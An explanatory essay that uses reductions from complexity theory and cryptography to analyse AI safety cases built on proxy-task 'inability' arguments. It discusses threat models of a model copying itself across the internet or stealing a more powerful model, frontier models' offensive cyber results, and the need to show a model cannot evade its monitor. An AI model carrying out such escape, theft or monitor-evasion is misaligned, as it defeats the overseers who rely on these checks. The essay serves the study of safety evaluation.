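# Reductions in cryptography and complexity theory as a model for arguing that a dangerous task is at least as hard as a test task

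## Why a failed test is taken to rule out a threat

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious damage, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or designing a pathogen. The company can't responsibly cause the damage as a test, so it picks a substitute task that is safer and easier to grade. If the model does badly on the substitute, the company concludes that the model could not do the dangerous one. Complexity theorists and cryptographers have made similar arguments since the 1970s, inferring the difficulty of one task from the difficulty of another, and they call the step that connects the two tasks a reduction.

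Written out, the company's reasoning is short:

1. If the model could do the threat task, it could do the proxy task.
2. The model cannot do the proxy task.
3. So the model cannot do the threat task.

The threat task is the harmful activity that the model may or may not be able to do, and the proxy task is what it faces in the test. The argument has two premises. The first, the implication claim, is that any system able to do the threat task would also succeed at the proxy task. The second, the measured failure, is that the model failed at the proxy task. Together they imply that the model cannot do the threat task, so anyone who doubts that conclusion has to doubt one of the premises. Evaluators put a great deal of work into measuring the failure, but the implication claim often rests on somebody's judgement that the two tasks are alike. What follows is mainly about the implication claim.

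If the model passes the proxy, it may or may not be able to carry out the threat, so the company can no longer use the test to rule the threat out. An easier proxy makes the implication claim more likely to be true, but it also makes the model less likely to fail. For example, anyone who can write a working attack on a web browser can presumably write a program that sorts a list, so the implication claim is nearly certain for a list-sorting proxy. But current models can all sort lists, so this proxy can't rule out the threat for any of them.

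### Safety cases and inability arguments

This reasoning is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, rail and civil aviation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the practice to AI catastrophes. The developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below some acceptable figure (the paper's example is 0.1%).

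They sort the available arguments into four kinds. The system cannot cause the catastrophe (inability); it cannot do so given the restrictions around it (control); it could, but will not (trustworthiness); or credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). An inability argument has to hold even if someone publishes the model and strips away every restriction. Developers were making such arguments before they had a name for them. As the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out, the argument is implicit whenever a developer cites capability tests as evidence of safety. (The institute is the British government body that tests advanced models.)

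Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments a standard form with six steps:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, with the intention that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
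3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those very tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
5. The system will go on failing throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as others modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with real users and with the AI system.

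Step 2 is the implication claim. Steps 3 and 4 make up the measured failure, since a low score means little if a better attempt to draw out the model's ability, which evaluators call elicitation, would have raised it. Step 5 extends the failure over time. Steps 1 and 6 guard against threats that nobody thought of.

Step 2 states what the designers intended but doesn't establish that they achieved it. Clymer and colleagues explain the step in three sentences, saying that direct tests would be dangerous, so developers could build safe tasks that reflect the dangerous ability, such as answering basic questions about bioweapon development. For step 4, by contrast, they list four ways in which fine-tuning could fail to reveal an ability, and call for more research.

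Their sample proxies, offered only as illustrations, vary a good deal in how well they support the implication. One threat is a system that survives and copies itself on the internet at a profit. Its proxy is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. That seems about right, because a program that supports itself online would very probably have to complete a sign-up form somewhere. Another threat is a system that breaks into a laboratory's servers over the network and steals a more powerful model. Its proxy is to spot authentication flaws when given a list of relevant information. But an intruder can also get in by tricking an employee out of a password, so a system that was good at deception and poor at finding flaws would fail the proxy and could still commit the theft.

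To guard against surprises, Clymer and colleagues suggest establishing a margin of safety. Developers can test the model on components of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it, and they can claim a margin if the model fails those too. For an early language model such as GPT-2, the margin is huge. Clymer and colleagues therefore rate inability arguments as potentially strong but hard to scale to more capable systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, and then no honest test would produce the failure that the argument requires.

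### A worked template for cyberattacks

Later the same year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, applied this form of argument to a single danger. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to settle with evidence. They first separate conventional attacks from novel ones. For novel attacks they propose no proxy, only monitoring after release and a plan for responding quickly, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has foreseen.

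The paper builds risk models for conventional attacks, each with a threat actor, a harm vector and a target. In its running example, a technical non-expert (the actor) discovers and exploits software vulnerabilities (the vector) to attack critical national infrastructure (the target). An AI model counts as dangerous if it raises the non-expert to the next tier, "cybersecurity apprentice". The paper advises developers to evaluate at least the easiest risk models, because a system too weak for those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This advice relies on another implication, one level above the proxies, that whoever can help with the harder attack can help with the easier one. That is plausible for human attackers, who tend to learn the basics first, but less obvious for an AI model, whose skills need not build up in that order.

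The proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of characters inside a target system. A computer can grade them because the solver either produces the string or doesn't. One suite of puzzles tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass marks, evaluators estimate how a non-expert and an apprentice would each score with only internet search. The model is then evaluated working alone, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to human participants. The developer must also show that the testers made a proper effort to get the model's best performance.

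Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters, or reasons why a step may fail, to the template. Two concern the proxies. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly, and total scores across puzzles might miss abilities that matter only in combination.

A deeper difficulty, which the paper does not list, is that it uses two different standards for proxies. It defines a proxy as a task that developers can feasibly test and on which performance "is correlated with" performance at the dangerous capability. Shortly afterwards, it calls the chosen proxies adequate if a model's failure to beat the threshold "implies" that the risk model is of no concern. (The clause can be read as requiring failure on one suite or on both. One is enough only if the attacker needs the model's help at both stages.) Implication is a much stronger standard than correlation, so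 a proxy can fully satisfy the definition and still be inadequate.

Suppose every model scores 30 points higher on the threat task than on the proxy, and evaluators draw the danger line at 50 on both. The scores are perfectly correlated, but a model that scores 40 on the proxy fails it and scores 70 on the threat task. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't show which of two tasks is harder, which is what the implication claim is about. Real correlations are also imperfect. They summarise a population of past models, with some exceptions, while a safety case concerns one new model, quite possibly trained differently.

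Setting the proxy threshold at 20 would fix the made-up example. The human baselines are meant to find the right threshold, but they describe how puzzle scores relate to real attacks when people do both, and Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in a study may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

Goemans and colleagues use both standards again when they justify the exercises. The puzzles may be good proxies because solving them takes steps similar to the ones the attack requires, or because they predict success at the attack in some other way. The first reason could support an implication, because if no attack can happen without a certain step, and the puzzle tests that step and nothing harder, then a model that fails the puzzle can't carry out the attack. Prediction supports only a probability. Probabilities may be all anyone should expect here, and they do suggest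 attaching them to the claims in later work. That is a fair defence of concluding that the risk is probably low, but someone would still have to find out how often a model fails the proxy and manages the threat anyway. The expert estimates and baseline experiments that the template relies on give only indirect evidence of that.

### Where such arguments stand in late 2026

Models now pass most of the cyberattack tests they used to fail. Goemans and colleagues named Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, as a possible source for their discovery suite. Scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, about a year after the template was published, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a security firm that tests models. Irregular keeps its own tasks private so that they do not leak into training data. On the hardest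 of those, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its model Astra, and so gave up the argument that the model lacked them. On September 1, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. The September finding needed a different kind of evidence, because passing a proxy test cannot establish that a model has these capabilities. OpenAI's evidence came from a task close to the threat itself. According to the *GPT-6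 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a hardened web browser that lacked some protections, and 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag tests as saturated, and its case for releasing the model rests on safeguards.

Two results in the card give reason to doubt that a failed test rules out a threat. Irregular tested Astra in sandboxes without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, it broke both the browser and a hardened operating system. The targets were different, and the two teams may have meant different things by "hardened". But a developer who had only Irregular's result might have wrongly claimed in a safety case that Astra could not defeat hardened software.

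Inability arguments have a mixed record in biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 recorded that the company could not rule out a level of help with weapons that called for stricter safeguards. At the more demanding level of novel weapons, inability arguments were still in use in September 2026. OpenAI judged that Astra fell short of its critical threshold in biology because the model scored below the line on all four proxies then in use. One proxy is to predict how single mutations change the behaviour of a human protein, SHP2, with about half of the measurements supplied. Astra scored 0.40 against a line of 0.60. OpenAI trusts this proxy because the task is more constrained than open-ended design, so poor performance on it may indicate limited ability at the threat. Because OpenAI states this reasoning, a critic can challenge it, for example by asking whether a designer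 could get by on laboratory trial and error without predicting well. The line has weaker support, since OpenAI calls it difficult to set and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

Anthropic reached a similar verdict that month on its own model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. MCNAIR's external *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommended that Anthropic develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. Usable tests were already scarce in April, when Anthropic reported in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the model saturated many of the most objective evaluations. That left the company to judge from performance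 trends and its staff's impressions.

The AI Security Institute had advised that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the thresholds, and that developers of stronger systems would have to argue from safeguards as well. But arguments from safeguards also contain inability claims. A developer who relies on a monitor has to show that the model cannot evade it, and Clymer and colleagues would support that claim with proxy tasks, again inferring that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail to evade the monitor.

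### The parallel with ciphers

Cryptographers also cannot establish that a cipher is safe by testing it. Apart from schemes whose secret key is as long as everything they encrypt, nobody knows how to prove a cipher unbreakable, because the proof would have to exclude every feasible method of attack, including methods that nobody has imagined. Lance Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes the same obstacle to settling whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check: an algorithm need not search for the answer, and could in principle read it off some quantity that looks irrelevant. So for many schemes cryptographers prove a weaker result, that anyone who broke the scheme could use the break to solve a problem on which everyone has failed, such as factoring large numbers. Their implication claim is a theorem, and the evidence that the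 problem is hard comes from the failures of generations of mathematicians rather than one model's failure in one test. Those failures still do not prove that the problem is hard, and confidence in encryption can change quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had urged agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately, after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems.

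## Reductions in complexity theory: direction, kind and instances

A reduction is a procedure that solves one problem, A, by calling a solver for another problem, B. If the procedure does little work of its own, a fast solver for B would give a fast solver for A. So if A has no fast solver, B can't have one either, which is why people say that B is at least as hard as A. "A reduces to B" can be read as "to solve A, it is enough to solve B", though to many newcomers it sounds as if B were the smaller problem.

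The procedure uses only the solver's answers, so it works with any solver for B, including one that nobody has invented yet. A reduction therefore avoids a problem that cryptographers face with ciphers, where no list of known attacks is ever complete.

An algorithm is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some fast algorithm solves. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not a fast algorithm can find one. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

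### Karp reductions and Cook reductions

A many-one reduction, or Karp reduction, converts each instance (one particular question) of A into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer. It calls the solver for B once, at the end, and returns the answer unchanged.

Take the formula (a or b or c) and (not-a or b or not-c). Each letter can be true or false, and the satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice makes the whole formula true. A Karp reduction turns this into a question about a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them:

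1. Draw a triangle for each bracket, with one vertex for each entry. The first triangle has vertices a, b and c, and the second has not-a, b and not-c.
2. Draw an edge between any two vertices that contradict each other. Here a conflicts with not-a, and c with not-c, so the triangles get two conflict edges between them.
3. Ask whether the graph has two vertices with no edge between them. (In general, ask for as many mutually unconnected vertices as there are brackets.)

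For example, no edge joins a in the first triangle to not-c in the second. This pair corresponds to an assignment in which a is true, c is false, and b can take either value. The first bracket is true because of a, and the second because of not-c.

Proving the reduction correct requires checking both directions. First, suppose the graph has two unconnected vertices. They can't be in the same triangle, so one comes from each bracket, and since they don't contradict each other, some choice makes both true and satisfies the formula. Conversely, suppose some choice satisfies the formula. Then each bracket has at least one true entry, and two true entries never contradict each other, so picking one from each bracket gives two unconnected vertices. Both directions are needed because a conversion that turned every formula into a graph with many unconnected vertices would give the right answer for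 every satisfiable formula and the wrong answer for all the others.

This formula is small enough to solve by eye (make b true). But the same recipe turns a formula with 1,000 brackets into a graph with 3,000 vertices, and a computer can draw the conflict edges in a moment because it has to compare fewer than 4.5 million pairs. So a fast way to find large sets of unconnected vertices would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so the graph problem is too.

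An oracle reduction, also called a Cook or Turing reduction, is more flexible. It can call the solver (the "oracle") many times, choose each question based on earlier answers, and process the answers in any way. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* gives a simple example. The knapsack problem, or subset-sum problem, is to decide whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Suppose a solver answers only yes or no, but someone wants the numbers themselves. Let the list be 2, 3, 7, 8 and the target 11.

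- Can 3, 7 and 8 make 9, the remainder if 2 is in the sum? No, so leave 2 out.
- Can 7 and 8 make 8, the remainder if 3 is in? Yes, so keep 3.
- Can 8 alone make 1, the remainder if 7 is in as well? No, so leave 7 out.

That leaves 8, and 3 + 8 = 11. A list of n numbers takes at most n calls, so finding a solution is not much harder than deciding whether one exists.

The choice between Cook and Karp reductions can change which problems count as equally hard. Given a solver for satisfiability, we can decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable by running the solver and reversing its answer. This is a Cook reduction but not a Karp reduction, which must leave the answer unchanged. Every satisfiable formula has a short proof that it is satisfiable, which is an assignment that makes it true. A Karp reduction between the two problems would imply that every unsatisfiable formula also has a short proof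 that it is unsatisfiable, which most complexity theorists doubt. So a claim that one problem is at least as hard as another is incomplete unless it specifies what the reduction may do.

### Chains, equivalence and "strictly easier"

Reductions are transitive. If A reduces to B and B reduces to C, then A reduces to C, because wherever the procedure for A calls a solver for B, it can instead run the procedure that solves B by calling C. The combined procedure still runs in polynomial time, since a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. So to show that a new problem is NP-hard, it's enough to reduce one NP-hard problem to it.

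Two problems are equivalent if each reduces to the other. A is strictly easier than B if A reduces to B and B does not reduce to A. Establishing the second condition requires a proof that no reduction from B to A exists, not just failed attempts to find one.

Satisfiability, for example, has been proved strictly easier than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Satisfiability reduces to halting because we can write a program that tries every choice of true and false, stops if one works, and otherwise loops forever. The formula is satisfiable exactly when this program stops. Halting does not reduce to satisfiability. A computer can solve satisfiability by brute force, so such a reduction would yield an algorithm for halting, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is none.

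As of late November 2026, nobody had published a proof of this kind for problems inside NP. If P = NP, a procedure can solve any problem in NP itself and then give the solver a ready-made instance with the same answer. Almost every problem in NP would then reduce to every other. A proof that any ordinary easy problem is strictly easier than satisfiability would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still described the P versus NP question as unsettled on November 28, 2026.

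That may change soon. Four days earlier, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He did so because Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. His confidence had earlier slipped from 97% when the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of letters. That refutation is compatible with P ≠ NP, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial. Even a proof that P = NP might come with an algorithm too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, "though not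 necessarily broken in practice".

### Reducing in the wrong direction

To show that a new problem is hard, one has to solve a problem already believed hard by calling a solver for the new one, and it's easy to do this backwards.

Suppose a wedding planner must divide the guests between two tables so that no two enemies sit together, and wants to prove that this is hard. The planner gives each guest a variable, which is true for table one and false for table two. For each pair of enemies x and y, the planner writes two clauses, (x or y) and (not-x or not-y), which force x and y to different tables. A satisfiability solver can then find a seating plan if one exists. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so the planner concludes that seating is hard too.

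But seating is easy. The planner can put one guest at table one, all of that guest's enemies at table two, all of their enemies at table one, and so on, until everyone is seated or two enemies are at the same table. If the remaining guests have no enemies among those seated, the planner starts again with one of them. The planner's reduction is correct, but it proves only that satisfiability is at least as hard as seating, which was already clear.

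The slip is harder to notice when both problems look hard. In the RSA encryption system, a public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. The sender raises the message to a public power and transmits the remainder on division by N. Anyone who can factor N can work out the secret key, so breaking RSA reduces to factoring, and factoring is at least as hard as breaking RSA. It's tempting to shorten this to "RSA is as hard to break as factoring", but that needs a reduction from factoring to breaking RSA. Aggarwal and Maurer, in *Breaking RSA Generically is Equivalent to Factoring*, described its existence in 2009 as a long-standing open problem. (An evaluator makes the same slip by arguing that a model able to pass the proxy task could carry out the threat, when an inability argument needs the converse.)

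### Hard instances and typical instances

Even a reduction in the right direction may prove less than a cryptographer needs. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on typical instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, and as Odlyzko points out, many NP-complete problems are easy on average. Encryption keys are chosen at random, so breaking a scheme must be hard on average. A scheme is worthless if one key in a million is unbreakable and the rest are easy to break.

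For a few problems, a reduction can solve any instance using a solver that works only on some random instances. Complexity theorists call such problems random self-reducible, and the discrete logarithm is the standard example. It involves a prime p and a base g whose powers leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1 when divided by p. Given one of those remainders, y, the task is to find an exponent x such that gˣ leaves remainder y.

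Suppose a solver succeeds on only 1% of the possible values of y and returns rubbish on the others. Here is how to use it on any y at all:

1. Pick a random whole number r from 0 to p − 2.
2. Multiply y by gʳ and take the remainder on division by p.
3. Give the result to the solver.
4. Check the answer by raising g to that power. If it's wrong, start again with a new r.
5. If it's right, subtract r (and add p − 1 if the result is negative).

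Suppose p = 101, g = 2, and the solver fails on y = 53. With r = 2, we multiply 53 by 2² to get 212, which leaves remainder 10 when divided by 101. If the solver succeeds on 10, it returns 25, because 2²⁵ also leaves remainder 10. Subtracting r gives 23, the answer for 53, because 2²³ leaves remainder 53.

Whatever y was, multiplying it by gʳ gives a number that is equally likely to be anything from 1 to p − 1, so each try has a 1% chance of success and the expected number of tries is 100. The first 100 tries all fail 37% of the time, but 500 failures in a row happen less than 1% of the time. A solver for 1% of instances can therefore be turned into a solver for all of them that takes roughly 100 times as long. So for a given p and g, the discrete logarithm can't be hard for a few values of y and easy for the rest.

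That shows only that any difficulty is spread evenly across instances with the same prime, not that the problem is hard. Difficulty can still vary between primes. If p − 1 has only small prime factors, as with p = 101, a known shortcut finds every logarithm quickly, so users have to choose the prime carefully.

### The fall of the Merkle–Hellman scheme

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. The public key is a list of n numbers. To encrypt a message of n binary digits, the sender adds up the numbers whose positions in the message hold a 1 and transmits the total. An eavesdropper has to work out which numbers went into the total, and that is a knapsack problem.

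The intended receiver would face the same problem and so needs a way around it. Merkle and Hellman used the fact that some knapsacks are easy to solve. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, which makes the list "superincreasing". If the total is 40, then 30 must be included, since the others add up to only 26. That leaves 10, so 14 is too large, and 7 must be included because 2 and 3 add up to only 5. The remaining 3 is in the list.

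The receiver keeps this list secret and disguises it, for example by multiplying each number by 17 and taking the remainder on division by 61. The public list becomes 34, 51, 58, 55, 22, which has no obvious pattern. A sender encrypts 01101 as 51 + 58 + 22 = 131. The receiver multiplies 131 by 18, which reverses the multiplication by 17, and takes the remainder on division by 61. The result is 40, from which the receiver recovers 01101 using the easy list. In the real scheme, the receiver also shuffles the list, and the numbers are enormous. With n = 100, the best known method for general knapsacks needs about 2⁵⁰ steps. According to Odlyzko, encryption could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, which made the scheme very attractive.

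But the NP-hardness of the knapsack problem did not protect the Merkle–Hellman scheme. Someone who can solve every knapsack can read the scheme's messages, so breaking the scheme reduces to the knapsack problem. As with the wedding planner, this shows only that breaking the scheme is at most as hard as the general problem. An attacker needs to solve only the knapsacks that the scheme produces, which are all easy ones in disguise. Merkle and Hellman could only hope that nobody would find a way to undo the disguise.

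There was also a theoretical reason to think that breaking Merkle–Hellman was probably easier than solving knapsacks in general. Odlyzko cites a result of Gilles Brassard that, roughly, breaking a cryptosystem can't be NP-hard unless "no" answers to NP problems always have short proofs, as "yes" answers do, and few people believe that "no" answers do. *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, by Adi Shamir, had argued the opposite, that under certain assumptions finding the hidden trapdoors was as hard as the general problem. Those assumptions presumably don't hold for the basic scheme, because in the spring of 1982 Shamir announced a polynomial-time attack on it, published in 1983 as *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem*.

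The attack exploits a trace left by the disguise. In the example, 34 × 18 is 10 × 61 with the secret number 2 left over, 51 × 18 is 15 × 61 plus 3, and 58 × 18 is 17 × 61 plus 7. Because the leftovers are small, the fractions 10/34, 15/51 and 17/58 all lie within 0.002 of 18/61. At realistic sizes, random numbers would almost never allow such close agreement. So the attacker looks for numerators that make roughly five such fractions nearly equal, and a theorem of Hendrik Lenstra makes that search fast when the number of unknowns is fixed. The attacker then knows roughly where the secret ratio (here 18/61) lies, and doesn't need its exact value, since infinitely many nearby ratios also turn the public list into an easy knapsack.

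Lagarias proved in *Performance Analysis of Shamir’s Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem* that the share of keys that survive the attack is at most a constant divided by n (for a fixed ratio of message length to ciphertext length). Nearly all of the scheme's keys were therefore breakable, even though the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Later attacks broke versions with several layers of disguise, and others solved many general knapsacks with very large numbers without assuming any hidden structure.

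Cryptographers are now having a related argument about lattice problems, which underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers. One such problem, learning with errors, is to solve linear equations to which small random errors have been added. Structured versions, in which the equations follow an algebraic pattern, allow shorter keys. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* on November 30 that an AI system had found a quantum algorithm that solves the structured versions in only slightly more than polynomial time, but that the generic problem had apparently not been broken. (He was going by the title of a paper that Anthropic had not yet released, and he considered the algorithm impractical even with a large quantum computer.) The parallel with Merkle–Hellman is only partial, because the structured schemes have reductions showing that random instances are about as hard as the worst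 ones. But these are the worst instances among structured lattices only, so the reductions give little assurance if the whole structured family is easy.

### Proving that a reduction does not exist

When people have failed for years to find a reduction, someone may try to prove that none exists. Such a proof is called a separation, and it usually rules out only reductions of a particular kind.

The best-known example concerns one-way permutations and key agreement. A one-way permutation shuffles the strings of a given length in a way that is easy to compute but hard to undo. In key agreement, two strangers, Alice and Bob, talk over a public line and end up with a secret that Eve, who hears everything, can't work out. One-way permutations are enough to build private-key encryption and digital signatures, among other things, but nobody had managed to build key agreement from them. Impagliazzo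 and Rudich (1990) explained why in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations*.

Most cryptographers believe that one-way permutations exist and that key agreement is possible, so Impagliazzo and Rudich couldn't simply refute the claim that the first implies the second. Instead, they imagined a world in which everyone has access to a black box that computes a randomly chosen permutation. This permutation is provably one-way, because no method of inverting it is better than trying inputs. They showed that if P = NP, an eavesdropper can break every key-agreement protocol in this world.

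If P = NP, Eve can simulate Alice by quickly generating a random history for her that fits the conversation so far, with made-up answers from the box. Eve then asks the real box every question that the simulated Alice asked, and repeats the process with a new history that also fits the real answers. After enough rounds, Eve has very probably asked every question that both Alice and Bob asked. We can assume that Alice and Bob each finish by asking the box about the secret itself, so the secret is among those questions.

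It follows that anyone who proves key agreement secure using only such a box has also proved P ≠ NP. This was a strong deterrent at the time, though it will deter nobody once someone proves P ≠ NP. It also follows that there is an imaginary world, with a second box added to make P = NP true there, in which one-way permutations exist and key agreement is impossible. So no proof that would carry over unchanged to every world with extra boxes can derive key agreement from one-way permutations, and this will hold even after a proof of P ≠ NP. Haitner, Omri and Zarosim, in *Limits on the Usefulness of Random Oracles*, summarise the result as showing that key agreement cannot be "black-box reduced" to one-way functions.

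The separation covers only black-box proofs. A proof could still work by examining the function's code, and Impagliazzo and Rudich name one construction, an identification scheme, that does this. The separation also doesn't make key agreement insecure, because cryptographers can build it from a stronger assumption, trapdoor functions, which are easy to undo for someone who holds a secret. It also doesn't exclude a modest advantage over Eve. Merkle had already found a protocol, based on any one-way function, in which Eve needs about the square of the time that Alice and Bob need, and Impagliazzo and Rudich left open whether anyone could do better.

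In *Breaking RSA May Not Be Equivalent to Factoring*, Boneh and Venkatesan applied the same approach to the missing reduction from factoring to RSA. With public exponent 3, breaking RSA means computing cube roots modulo N, so the reduction would have to factor N using a cube-root solver. Boneh and Venkatesan considered reductions that only add, subtract, multiply and divide, and that call the solver at most a logarithmic number of times. They showed how to convert any such reduction into an algorithm that factors N without the solver. So if factoring is hard, no such reduction exists.

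The conversion works because the reduction always has the cube of the number it requests from the solver. An algebraic method finds a factor of N by producing a number that is zero modulo one of the secret primes but not the other. Boneh and Venkatesan treat the missing cube root as an unknown, x, and run Euclid's algorithm for common divisors on two polynomials in x. The calculation must come out differently for the two primes, and that difference reveals a factor. Removing each call multiplies the work by a constant, so they can't allow many calls. *RSA+* (2023) points out a gap in their proof, which assumes that certain polynomials never factor modulo a prime. The assumption holds for exponent 3 but can fail for exponent 7 (modulo 11, for instance).

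Boneh and Venkatesan stress that they found no weakness in RSA. Breaking RSA could be easier than factoring and still be infeasible. Their result also does not rule out reductions that make many calls to an RSA-breaking algorithm or manipulate the binary digits of the numbers.

Aggarwal and Maurer found evidence that breaking RSA is instead as hard as factoring. They proved that any efficient algorithm that breaks RSA using only arithmetic and tests of equality can be converted into an efficient algorithm for factoring. This is compatible with Boneh and Venkatesan's result because the two results restrict different things. Boneh and Venkatesan restrict the reduction and allow any RSA solver, so the reduction can use only the solver's answers. Aggarwal and Maurer restrict the solver, and their conversion uses its internal steps. Neither result covers the case where both the RSA solver and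 the reduction work on binary digits, so breaking RSA could still turn out to be as hard as factoring, or easier.

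## How a security proof works, step by step

Nobody has settled whether breaking RSA is as hard as factoring, so cryptographers who build on RSA usually assume directly that nobody can undo the RSA operation on a random number without the secret key. Then they prove that some larger scheme, such as a method for signing contracts, is at least as hard to break as RSA. The problem they assume to be hard is the proof's reference problem.

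Designers used to work without such proofs. Someone proposed a scheme, others looked for attacks, and the designer patched whatever they found. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, recalls meeting this method in a four-act play explaining Kerberos, a login system from MIT. A developer named Athena keeps revising her design as an adversary named Euripides keeps breaking it. Kerberos is finished when he has no more complaints, which shows only that he can't think of another attack.

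Around 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed instead to define exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as success, and then prove by reduction that no attacker succeeds unless some well-known problem is easy. Their approach took a while to reach engineers. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) explains that the early schemes were slow and that theorems about "polynomial time" don't specify how long a key to use. In the 1990s Bellare and Rogaway developed a practice-oriented version, which deals with schemes fast enough for real products and quantifies how much computation they withstand.

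### The parts of a proof

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, are long-standing critics of how cryptographers use these proofs, but their list of the parts is a fair one. It has four components, and a fifth stage that ideally follows:

1. A description of the scheme, covering every step, including how users choose keys and what they check.
2. A security definition, which fixes what the adversary is trying to achieve, how it can interact with the scheme and how much computing power it has.
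3. The assumptions, for example that factoring is hard.
4. The proof, which shows that if an adversary succeeds, at least one of the assumptions is false.
5. An interpretation, which tells practitioners what the theorem guarantees and no more.

The adversary is any algorithm that breaks the scheme under the rules of the security definition, not a particular person or a known attack.

Hardly anyone defends the name "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes prefer "argument" to "proof" because outsiders assume a proof is certain and too technical for them to question. Bellare, who helped build the field, sometimes says "reductionist security", partly because the central step is probably writing the definition, which involves no proof.

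A security proof aims to show that if the reference problem is hard, the scheme is secure. Cryptographers prove the contrapositive, which is logically equivalent and says that if some adversary breaks the scheme, then a certain procedure solves the reference problem. This lets them suppose they have a successful adversary and work out how to use it, since nobody can prove security by ruling out attacks one at a time.

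### Signatures and what counts as forging one

Full-domain-hash signatures make a good example because the whole proof fits on a page. The following account uses the version in Bellare and Rogaway's *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (1996). They had proposed the scheme three years earlier.

A digital signature is a number attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The scheme needs a trapdoor permutation, which is a shuffle that anyone can do but only the holder of a secret, the trapdoor, can easily undo. RSA is the usual choice. With N = 55 and public exponent 3, RSA cubes a number and takes the remainder after dividing by 55, so 2 goes to 8, and 9 goes to 14 (because 729 is 13 × 55 + 14). Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out that raising the result to the 27th power, again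 taking the remainder, reverses the cubing. In practice, N has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret.

The shuffle has to be hard to undo on average, not at every point, since anyone can see that 8 came from 2.

The simplest way to sign is to treat the message as a number and apply the reverse shuffle to it, so the signature on 14 is 9. A recipient cubes 9, gets 14, and accepts. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) describes two ways to cheat. An attacker can start by picking a signature, such as 7, and cube it to get 13, which makes 7 a valid signature on 13. An attacker who wants a signature on 51 can also combine signatures on other numbers. The signer might refuse to sign 51 but agree to sign 8 and 27, whose signatures are 2 and 3. Since 8 × 27 leaves remainder 51, the signature on 51 is 2 × 3 = 6.

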